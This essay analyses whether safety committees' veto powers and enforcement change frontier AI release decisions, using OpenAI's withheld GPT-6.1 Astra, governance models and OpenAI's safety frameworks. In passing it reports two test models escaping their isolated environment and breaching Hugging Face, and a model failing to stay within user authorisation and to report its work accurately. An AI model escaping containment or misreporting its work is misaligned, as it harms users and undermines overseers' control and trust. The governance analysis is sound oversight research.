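# Whether Safety Vetoes and Enforcement Change Release Decisions at Frontier AI Developers

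## What a safety veto is and what would count as a changed release

Some companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models give a committee, an officer or a trust formal power over the release of new models, so that someone who does not stand to gain from a launch can stop a dangerous one. It is hard to tell whether this power changes what the companies release, and a recent decision by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the difficulty.

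On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and for telling the user what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, so it changed an existing release plan after the tests went badly.

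The OpenAI Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that oversees safety and can halt releases. CBS News, Rai and Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, all attributed the decision to halt this release to the company, and none mentioned a vote or an order by the committee. The committee may have refused the launch in private, or it may have heard about a decision that executives had already made. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but added that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

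A safety committee's formal power to halt a release changes a decision only if the developer would have decided differently without that power. If OpenAI would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 even with a committee that could not halt anything, the power made no difference to that decision. If it would have launched the model under such a committee, the power is what held the model back. The announcement alone is not enough to establish which is true, because we cannot observe what OpenAI would have done if the committee had lacked the power.

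Whether a launch plan changed is therefore weak evidence about a veto's influence. Executives can cancel a launch that no committee would have stopped. They can also launch on schedule even though the committee influenced them, if they set the schedule with its likely objections in mind (an anticipation effect).

### Developers, stages of release and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers deploy their models in stages. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment can then mean restricted access, for a few chosen customers or testers, or general access, for anyone who signs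 up.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar set of stages, starting with research, in which models run inside sealed-off computer environments, followed by internal deployment to employees and then external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

The stages matter because a power over release usually applies only at the last one. A company can withhold a model from the public and keep using it in-house. Jain drew roughly this distinction in a comment in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A veto over public release would not cover the growing number of their most advanced systems that Stix and colleagues expect developers to keep entirely in-house, perhaps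 for as long as the systems are in use.

Developers set out most of their own release rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company also commits to sufficiently minimising the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

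A framework of this kind sets conditions, but somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the framework is only as strict as that person's judgement. It also does not cover every reason for holding a model back. For example, the faults Jain named in GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its behaviour on ordinary tasks, and Jain did not present them as crossing a capability threshold.

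### Vetoes and weaker powers

The release decision is the choice to release a model generally, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. A reserved veto right is a formal power to stop or delay a release, held by a body other than the executives who want the release. An advisory power is a right to be consulted and to make recommendations, which the decision-maker may overrule. People use "veto" loosely for both powers, but an invented company can illustrate the difference. Its chief executive wants to launch a model on 1 March, and its safety committee has doubts.

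- Under a full veto, the launch needs the committee's signature. The committee declines to sign, and the model stays in the building for as long as the committee keeps declining.
- Under a power to delay, the committee can hold the launch for thirty days while engineers run more tests. On 31 March the chief executive may launch, whatever the tests have found.
- Under a duty to consult, the chief executive must show the committee the test results and listen to its answer. All five members object. The launch goes ahead on 1 March and nobody has broken a rule.
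- With advice alone, a committee member writes to the chief executive recommending a wait. The chief executive had no duty to ask and has none to reply.

A full veto and a power to delay are both reserved veto rights; the other two arrangements are advisory. OpenAI has both types. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews risk assessments and safeguards. The SAG is advisory because it may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The SSC, by contrast, has authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge in 2024.

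The distinction between advice and a veto can be unclear in practice. An adviser with no formal power to stop a launch may still stop it by threatening to resign publicly, and a committee with a full veto may approve whatever the chief executive proposes. We can therefore learn fairly little from a formal power until we know more about the circumstances in which its holders work.

### Six conditions for a veto to have force

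Six circumstances seem likely to matter most, though some may matter much more than others. These are hypotheses to test against the evidence.

1. The body hears about the release in time. Members who learn of a launch from the news cannot stop it, and members who see the test results the evening before can hardly weigh them. The SSC gets its briefings on safety evaluations from the company's leadership, according to Peters, so it depends on the people whose decisions it oversees. It also depends on staff who are willing to raise problems. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, were describing their own case, and they had an obvious interest in how readers saw it. The state of the teams that do the testing bears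 on this too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

2. The release needs the body's approval. A committee that must say yes can block a launch by doing nothing, whereas a committee that may say no has to notice the launch, meet, agree and act before the date arrives. Small words in a policy matter here. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, and "may" leaves open what happens when nobody asks for a review.

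3. The body is independent of those who want the release. Members who report to the chief executive, or whose wealth depends on the next launch, have reasons to approve that have nothing to do with safety.

4. The members are willing to refuse. Refusal can be expensive. When OpenAI released its next Astra model in November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A committee that has never refused anything may have lacked the nerve, or may never have met a release that deserved refusal, and from outside the two look the same.

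5. Somebody detects a bypass and punishes it. A bypass is a release or test that goes ahead without a review that the developer's rules require. (Overruling advice is not a bypass. Failing to ask for it, where the rules demand consultation, is.) Enforcement means detecting breaches of a rule and imposing consequences for them, and a sanction is the consequence itself, such as dismissal, a fine or a court order.

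6. The executives cannot easily remove the members. If the chief executive can replace the committee on Tuesday, its refusal on Monday is worth about a day.

A sanction is no use against a breach that nobody notices. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety controls. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this sort of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors with such access may well find a flaw in a model, but they are less likely to discover a skipped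 review, since the evidence would mostly be in conversations and messages between staff.

### Five outcomes, from unchanged to withheld

The scale below measures how far a release departs from what the developer planned before the safety review, from no change to the largest change.

| Outcome | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Releases the model when, how and to whom it had planned |
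| Extra safeguards | Keeps to the planned date and users, but adds protections |
| Delayed | Releases the model later than planned |
| Restricted | Releases the model to fewer people than planned, or without some of its functions |
| Withheld | Does not release the model |

The order is rough because a year's delay costs a company much more than a week's, and may cost more than a restriction that shuts out a handful of customers. A single release can also fall under several headings.

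Extra safeguards are the easiest outcome to overlook, because the launch looks normal. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for the models it released in November 2026. Testers had found that the models resisted "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) less well than before, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect a change.

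News reports and commentators described OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra differently. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, Beaumont called the decision a delay, and Bloomberg later wrote that the company had "scrapped" the update. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the announcement and 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have launched, depending on the day in October. OpenAI withheld one version, but it delayed customers' access to a better Astra by only a few weeks, or perhaps not at all, since GPT-6.2 might have arrived in November anyway. The fairest description is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and released a successor within two months.

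### Rival causes

Even when a release clearly changed, the veto may not have been the reason. The change may have had a rival cause, such as an incident, government pressure, commercial timing or the executives' own caution. All of these were present in September 2026.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. So its managers were already slowing things down before GPT-6.1 Astra came up for release. OpenAI also faced political pressure, since executives of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already endorsed a rival's call for the industry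 to slow down, which is some evidence that the company's leadership was cautious or wanted to appear so.

OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day, and a new model would have been a natural thing to show there, so the company gave up a commercial opportunity. But it had added two other models to its range the week before and said that more would follow soon, which made the loss smaller.

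Even if another cause, such as an incident, helped stop a release, the veto may also have mattered. The incident may have made committee members more willing to refuse, or made executives expect a refusal. The executives and the committee might also each have stopped the model on their own, in which case removing the committee's veto would have changed nothing, even though its members were ready to use it. A record that executives asked to launch, the committee refused, and the launch did not happen would distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI's public statements about GPT-6.1 Astra contain no such record.

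Nobody appears to have tested the effect of safety vetoes directly by assigning them at random to some AI developers and not others, so the available evidence is indirect. Developers' documents can show what powers a body holds on paper, but not whether its members use them. Sworn testimony can show how people inside a company reached a particular decision, though it depends on the witness's memory and interests. Release records can show what a developer released, when and with what limits, but seldom why. A natural experiment, which compares organisations affected by a law or other outside event with similar ones that were not, comes closest to measuring cause and effect. However, studies of this kind concern other industries, and applying their results to AI requires an argument that the industries are similar enough.

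## What theory predicts about vetoes and penalties

Four models of vetoes and penalties from economics and political science are relevant to release decisions. Two describe companies, one describes American presidents and one describes crime. These models can show which circumstances make a veto matter, and therefore what to look for in the records, but they cannot establish that a veto changed a particular release.

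### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior and a subordinate, such as a board of directors and its managers. The subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one. The superior can overrule him, and does if she has studied the projects herself and prefers another. If she hasn't studied them, she approves his recommendation, because she expects a project he likes to be better for her than either no project or one chosen blindly. He then has real authority, although she still has formal authority.

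Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety committee knows enough to judge 30% of proposed releases for itself, while the executives know enough to judge 90%. Although the committee can veto any of 100 releases, it decides only 30 on its own judgment. The executives understand 63 of the other 70, and the committee approves those on their word. Nobody understands the last 7, so they don't go ahead.

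The superior can raise her share by investigating more, at a cost. Aghion and Tirole write her expected payoff as

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation

where B is the value to her of the project she would choose herself, E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α is the fraction of B she can expect when he chooses. If α is close to 1 she loses little by trusting him, so she investigates less. If α is low she has good reason to investigate, but a superior with many subordinates can't spare much effort for each.

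Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the superior starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and each day of investigation delays the product's profits. The sooner a rival product will make this one obsolete, the less time she spends investigating. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. This time pressure should worry anyone who relies on safety committees, since OpenAI replaced the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra with a successor within seven weeks.

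However, the uninformed superior approves everything only because Aghion and Tirole assume that any project the subordinate recommends is at least as good for her as doing nothing. That assumption fits AI releases badly. In a footnote, they drop it and suppose that one project would do her real harm. She can then use her formal authority to get the information she lacks, by refusing every project until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful one.

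A committee that fears a dangerous model is in much the same position, and it can use the same tactic if the launch needs its approval and it can check the evidence. It can check a test result by asking outsiders to rerun the test, but it can't easily tell whether engineers left out a test that would have gone badly.

In this model, the power to stop a release after launch is weaker than the power to approve it beforehand. Reversing a project that has already started is expensive, so the superior accepts small losses and reverses the project only when she discovers a large one.

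Strictness could also discourage staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, and a company's own safety staff might likewise do less if they expect a committee to redo their work. But Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. At most, this suggests that a veto tied to written thresholds should discourage staff less than one that rests on the committee's general impression.

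### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

The committee lacks information partly because gathering it takes time and effort, but the chief executive may also choose to withhold it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005 working paper; published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and needs his information for both.

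In their model, the chief executive knows something about the company's options that the board may not. If he shares it, the board gives him better advice, but it also becomes more likely to make the decision itself. He wants to keep control because he values it and because he prefers a different project from the shareholders'. A more independent board intervenes more readily, so at some level of independence the risk of losing control outweighs the benefit of the advice, and he stops sharing.

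The threshold, on a scale of independence from 0 to 1, is

(V₀ − V₁) ÷ (V₁ × (b − V₁))

where V₀ is the uncertainty he faces without useful advice, V₁ is the uncertainty left after an informed board has advised him, and b is the value he puts on control. (The formula applies when b is larger than V₁. A result above 1 means that he would confide in any board.) V₀ is fixed in the model at one twelfth, or about 0.083. If his preferred project differs from the shareholders' by an invented 0.05, V₁ comes to about 0.016. With b at 5, he shares information with any board whose independence is below about 0.85. With b at 10, the threshold falls to about 0.42. These units mean nothing outside the model, but the direction is important: the more a chief executive values control, the friendlier a board must be before he will confide in it.

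Shareholders may do better with an informed board that is somewhat friendly to management than with a strict but uninformed one. Independence and timely information, two of the conditions for a forceful veto, can therefore conflict.

One remedy is to have different people advise and monitor the chief executive, as some European countries do with separate management and supervisory boards. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive then talks freely to his advisers. But unless he cares very little about control, he tells the monitors nothing, and they have to rely on what they learn themselves. Separating a safety committee from the executives' advisers would therefore protect the advice, but it would not get the executives to share information with the committee.

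I think the model's fit to safety committees turns on whether the chief executive wants their advice at all.

If the advice removes no uncertainty, V₀ equals V₁ and the threshold drops to zero. The chief executive then shares nothing with any board that monitors him and that he would rather keep at a distance. A chief executive who is eager to launch may see a safety committee as this kind of board, in which case a friendlier committee wouldn't make him more candid.

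Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board can't simply punish silence, partly because part-time directors may not know what to ask for. Directors know more about what to ask for when a safety framework lists the required tests, or when staff or outside testers report directly to the committee. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence won't improve governance unless boards also get better access to information.

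### Why vetoes can be rare and still matter

In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron examined how American presidents use the veto to win concessions from Congress. In the simplest model, Congress makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer by passing a bill, which the president either signs or vetoes. A veto keeps the existing law in place unless two thirds of both chambers override it.

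The same logic applies to a hypothetical release. The executives want to launch after two weeks of testing, but the committee would rather block the launch than accept less than six. If the executives know this and would rather wait six weeks than not launch, they propose six and the committee approves. The committee's power to veto has added four weeks of testing, although the record contains no veto. If the executives instead misjudge the committee and propose four weeks, it refuses and they come back with six, so the record contains a refusal only because of their mistake.

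In a later essay, *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron explains that actual vetoes therefore require both disagreement and some uncertainty. He uses the term "anticipation effects" for what lawmakers do to avoid a veto, such as softening or dropping a bill.

Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. For very important bills, the rate was as high as 20% when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Congress often revised and repassed important bills after a veto, and it made some concession in 80% of these cases, according to an online summary of Cameron's book. Veto threats can also win concessions. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* describes three decades in which vetoes fell sharply while presidents continued to threaten them routinely.

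This is good evidence that vetoes and threats extract concessions. The evidence that the veto changes bills nobody vetoed or threatened to veto is much weaker, because there has been no president without the veto to compare against. Cameron leaves open how much anticipating a veto changes ordinary legislation.

With a president, who can read the bill, the main uncertainty is what he will accept. A safety committee may also be unsure what it is approving, so executives who expect it to refuse a release can either fix the model or hide the fault. Expecting a veto makes releases safer only if hiding the fault is harder than fixing it.

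### What a count of vetoes leaves out

Two hypothetical developers would each make ten unsafe releases if they had no safety committee. Staff at the first expect the committee to refuse unsafe models, so they fix eight before review, and the committee blocks the other two. Staff at the second fix nothing in advance, and the committee hears about only five of the ten releases and blocks three.

| | Committee that staff expect to refuse | Committee that hears of half the releases |
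|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases without a committee | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed before review | 8 | 0 |
| Refused | 2 | 3 |
| Released unsafe | 0 | 7 |
| Decisions changed | 10 | 3 |

The half-informed committee would rank higher on a count of refusals, three to two, although it changed fewer than a third as many decisions. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn that measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates requires correcting for proposals that subordinates never made.

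This correction can overstate the veto's effect. The eight fixes count only if staff would not have made them without the veto. If staff would have made five of them anyway, the veto changed five decisions rather than ten. A company can always claim that its committee influences staff who anticipate a refusal, but the claim is weak without evidence that staff changed something because they expected one.

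### When skipping the review pays

Everything above assumes that executives submit the release to the committee. Whether they would skip the review is a question about deterrence, and the standard treatment is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

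Let G be the gain from bypassing a review, p the chance of detection and punishment, and S the sanction. The developer gains G and expects to lose p × S, so a bypass pays when

G > p × S

Suppose launching without review is worth $100 million to a developer (the figures here are invented). The sanction must exceed $500 million to deter the launch if the chance of detection is 0.2, but only $125 million if the chance is 0.8. Without a sanction, detection deters no one, and only developers who would comply anyway follow the rule. A low cap on fines has nearly the same effect. If the largest possible fine is $50 million, the launch is profitable even when detection is certain.

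Raising S on paper costs little, but raising p requires inspectors, access and time. Becker asked how much enforcement is worth paying for, and his answer allows some offences to go unpunished because catching every offender would cost too much. He also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. If they are right, a large fine that nobody expects to pay will deter less than the formula implies.

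The gain from bypassing the committee also depends on how often it refuses releases, so a stricter committee needs stronger enforcement. Executives have no reason to avoid a committee that approves everything. Suppose a refusal would cost the developer $100 million and 20% of bypasses are detected. If the committee refuses one release in ten, skipping its review is worth $10 million on average, and a sanction above $50 million deters it. If the committee refuses eight in ten, skipping review is worth $80 million, and the sanction must exceed $400 million.

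The formula simplifies how real companies decide by treating the developer as one person who weighs every dollar equally. An executive may get only a small part of the gain from a breach and still lose his job over it, so dismissal could deter him even when a fine wouldn't deter the company. S should also include informal losses, such as customers or researchers who leave. Some bypasses involve no calculation, because staff disagree about whether a minor update needs a review or nobody remembers to ask. Clearer rules would prevent more of these bypasses than larger fines would.

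### Executives who would have held back anyway

A developer that gives a committee a veto may be run by people who care about safety and would hold back dangerous models without it. Cameron's model partly supports this objection, since a veto has no effect when its holder agrees with the proposal. The objection also makes companies harder to compare. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress that a board's make-up and its actions depend on common causes. If cautious founders both appoint strong committees and release cautiously, the committees will look effective even if they do nothing.

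A veto that is redundant now can matter later, because executives' incentives change. If executives put the cost of the harm a model might do at $200 million and the value of launching it at $50 million, they hold it back, and the committee's veto is redundant. If a rival then announces a similar model and launching first becomes worth $300 million, the executives want to launch, though they care about the harm as much as before. A committee that considers only the harm still refuses, so its veto now prevents the launch.

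This makes a veto something like insurance, and a run of releases in which it made no difference is weak evidence that it never will. But the reply holds only if the pressure doesn't affect the committee. Members who own shares, or who believe the company must win the race for safety's sake, may change their minds along with the executives. The executives might also abolish the veto once it starts to constrain them.

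### Whether members would dare to refuse

Members who can lose their seats have a reason to save their refusals for later. Suppose a member expects to stop five more dangerous releases over the rest of her term, after this one, and refusing today carries a 50% chance of removal. Refusing would stop one release now, but she would stop two and a half fewer later, on average, so she lets this one through. The same reasoning may apply next time, and if she follows it every time, she never stops a release.

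Executives who notice that veto holders are afraid to use the veto will stop adjusting their plans. In the example of the ten unsafe releases, the two visible refusals would disappear, and so would the hidden effect, the eight fixes that staff made only because they expected a refusal.

Adams and Ferreira cite a 1998 model by Warther in which boards are passive partly because management can eject directors. They also quote Joseph Bower's remark that formally outvoting a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him. A formal refusal can therefore become a contest over who stays. A similar contest occurred at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

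People with a veto may keep using it even when doing so hurts them. Cameron describes research finding that from 1956 to 1992, major vetoes lowered presidents' approval ratings when their opponents controlled Congress, and presidents used them anyway. But Congress can't remove a president over a veto except by impeachment. Fixed terms, and appointment by someone other than the chief executive, would partly protect committee members in the same way. Publicity might also help, if removing a member after a refusal would alarm staff, customers or regulators.

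### What one should observe

Each model implies a pattern that the records could confirm or contradict.

| Model | What one should find if it applies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Tirole: real authority | Committees change more releases when they have time and their own sources, and approve nearly everything that reaches them late | Committees with little time or information change releases as often as well-informed ones |
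| Adams and Ferreira: friendly boards | Executives brief a committee less fully after it becomes more independent, unless it gains its own access to staff and tests | Briefings stay as full, or improve, without any new access |
| Cameron: veto bargaining | Refusals are rare and concentrate on important, disputed releases, while staff revise plans before review and after threats | Plans go through review unrevised, even when staff expect objections |
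| Becker: deterrence | Bypasses become more common as the gain from launching rises, and less common as detection or sanctions increase | Bypasses are equally common whatever the gain, the detection rate or the sanction |

Launch plans dated before and after review would help distinguish a committee that approves everything from one that staff take seriously, as would the test results the committee saw and the date it received them. The veto probably had an effect if plans changed after staff discussed a likely refusal, but probably had none if the results arrived the night before launch and the plan stayed the same.

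## What the developers' own documents let safety bodies do

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model. An internal group advises him, and a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can stop a release, but the company's main published rules don't require him to wait for the committee's approval. OpenAI has spread these rules over several documents since 2023 and has repeatedly changed its wording about who can stop a release.

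The most detailed document is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, gave two reasons for urgently strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.

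OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten framework by early November. On 1 September it still linked to the 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, and its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. The 2025 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules in force, although staff may already be following newer ones.

In that text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. It then classified Astra as Critical while still citing the old version. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It may have met that condition in *Path to Astra*, which has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. But OpenAI published those requirements when it already had the model,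 so it had an obvious reason to choose requirements the model could meet.

### From test results to a launch decision

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must test every frontier model it plans to release externally and any update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. But the SAG can decide only the cases that someone brings to it, and an engineer who thinks an update is routine has no reason to refer it.

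Testing begins with automated evaluations. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, and staff send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer look, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The SAG considers the scores but isn't bound by them, since OpenAI also wants a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so two groups of reviewers could read the same report and disagree.

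For a model with High capability, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could contribute to severe harm, what protections exist, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.

Simply withholding the model isn't on that list. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A group that follows these instructions will mostly propose extra safeguards or restricted access, so its influence would show up mainly in those outcomes. The absence of withheld models would be little evidence of whether OpenAI listens to the group.

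Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on 15 May, and on 1 May the SAG concludes that a filter meant to block dangerous requests fails too often. The SAG recommends releasing the model only to vetted customers. The chief executive, or someone he has designated, can accept the recommendation, ask for a better filter or launch to everyone on 15 May. Staff must document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and other employees can ask for a summary, but this record wouldn't stop the launch.

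The chief executive or his designate also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and need his approval to stay for another. The chair makes any final decisions, so a majority can't force a recommendation that the chair opposes. This leaves the group poorly placed to resist a launch, though it may still be able to advise well. Under Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, a chief executive would tell such a group more than he tells an independent committee, because it can't take the decision away from him.

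OpenAI is less specific about who runs the tests. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes how OpenAI gave that job to its preparedness team, whose reports would go to the SAG and the company's leadership. The 2025 version of the framework doesn't name a team to produce the reports. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but doing so would not have broken the framework. Whoever took over the work would still have to produce a Capabilities Report, but the framework doesn't set a minimum for how many people do the work, what expertise they have or how much time they get.

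### Launching without the advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot delay a decision by taking a long time to give its advice. The company's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the group has no power to "filibuster".

This sentence makes it hard to say what would count as a bypass. A product manager who ships a covered model without telling the SAG has clearly bypassed it, but a chief executive who does the same can cite this sentence in defense. The sentence could be read as applying only when the SAG is slow or deadlocked, because elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to testing every covered model and submitting the results to the SAG. The word "filibuster" supports that narrower reading, but OpenAI did not write the limit down.

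A similar problem affects the framework's central promise, that OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do, but leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. If the chief executive launches a model after the SAG finds its safeguards insufficient, he has broken the promise if the SAG's assessment is decisive. But the wording about final decisions suggests that his own judgment is decisive, in which case he keeps the promise whenever he declares himself satisfied.

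OpenAI's framework is even vaguer about what happens to someone who breaks the rules. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms one. The framework lists no sanctions and names nobody to impose them or to investigate the chief executive. In terms of the deterrence formula, OpenAI has left the size of the sanction open, and the chance of detection depends largely on whether colleagues notice a breach and report it.

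OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of capability and its reasons for deploying a major model, but not what its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended. Outsiders reading the launch documents could therefore learn why the chief executive approved a release without learning that the SAG had advised against it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets a lower threshold for the risks it covers, including those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, which gives a regulator a record to check. But it doesn't change who makes the final decision on deployment. For details of deployment governance, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives that decision to leadership. In Europe, the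 directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks, though the text gives them no explicit power to stop a launch.

### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its power

The SAG's weakness would matter less if a strong body had authority over the chief executive. Under the December 2023 framework, the board of directors had that authority, including what MediaNama called "a veto power" over leadership's decisions about models. At the time, Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI had just failed, and the board had no specialised safety committee.

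According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the company announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, so the executive responsible for launches sat on the committee meant to oversee them. At first the committee could only make recommendations. It spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and reported to the full board.

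The board adopted the committee's recommendations in September 2024 and made it independent. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee, "along with the full board", would have authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

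The announcement leaves unclear whether four committee members could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed. The committee looks weaker in the April 2025 framework, where it can review decisions and demand information, but "the Board may reverse a decision". Six months later, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's own authority much clearer.

| Date | Body that can stop a release | Its power as described |
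|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The board | Veto leadership's decisions |
| September 2024 | The SSC "along with the full board" | Delay a release until OpenAI addresses safety concerns |
| April 2025 | The board, with the SSC reviewing | Reverse a decision or order a different course |
| October 2025 | The SSC | Require safeguards, up to halting a release |

None of these versions requires the committee to approve a model before launch. The April 2025 wording is the least favourable, because a decision can be reversed only after leadership has made it, and OpenAI sets no minimum interval between the decision and the launch. If leadership approves a model on Monday evening for release on Tuesday morning, the board has one night to reverse the decision. Based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a body in this position will probably tolerate small problems and intervene only over large ones.

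### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, could object to OpenAI's reorganisation because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. After negotiating with Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI instead put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in control of it. Jennings agreed in October 2025 not to object, on conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

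Under the conditions, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all of that board's meetings as an observer. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus any further information they get about safety and security.

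The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds covers faults outside the Preparedness Framework, such as those of GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee could have halted that release without showing that the model had crossed any threshold.

The commitment is less clear about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment, and it can require protective measures, but the strongest measure in the text is halting a *release*. The committee could presumably demand tighter security around an internal model, but it is debatable whether it could stop a training run or order staff to stop using the model.

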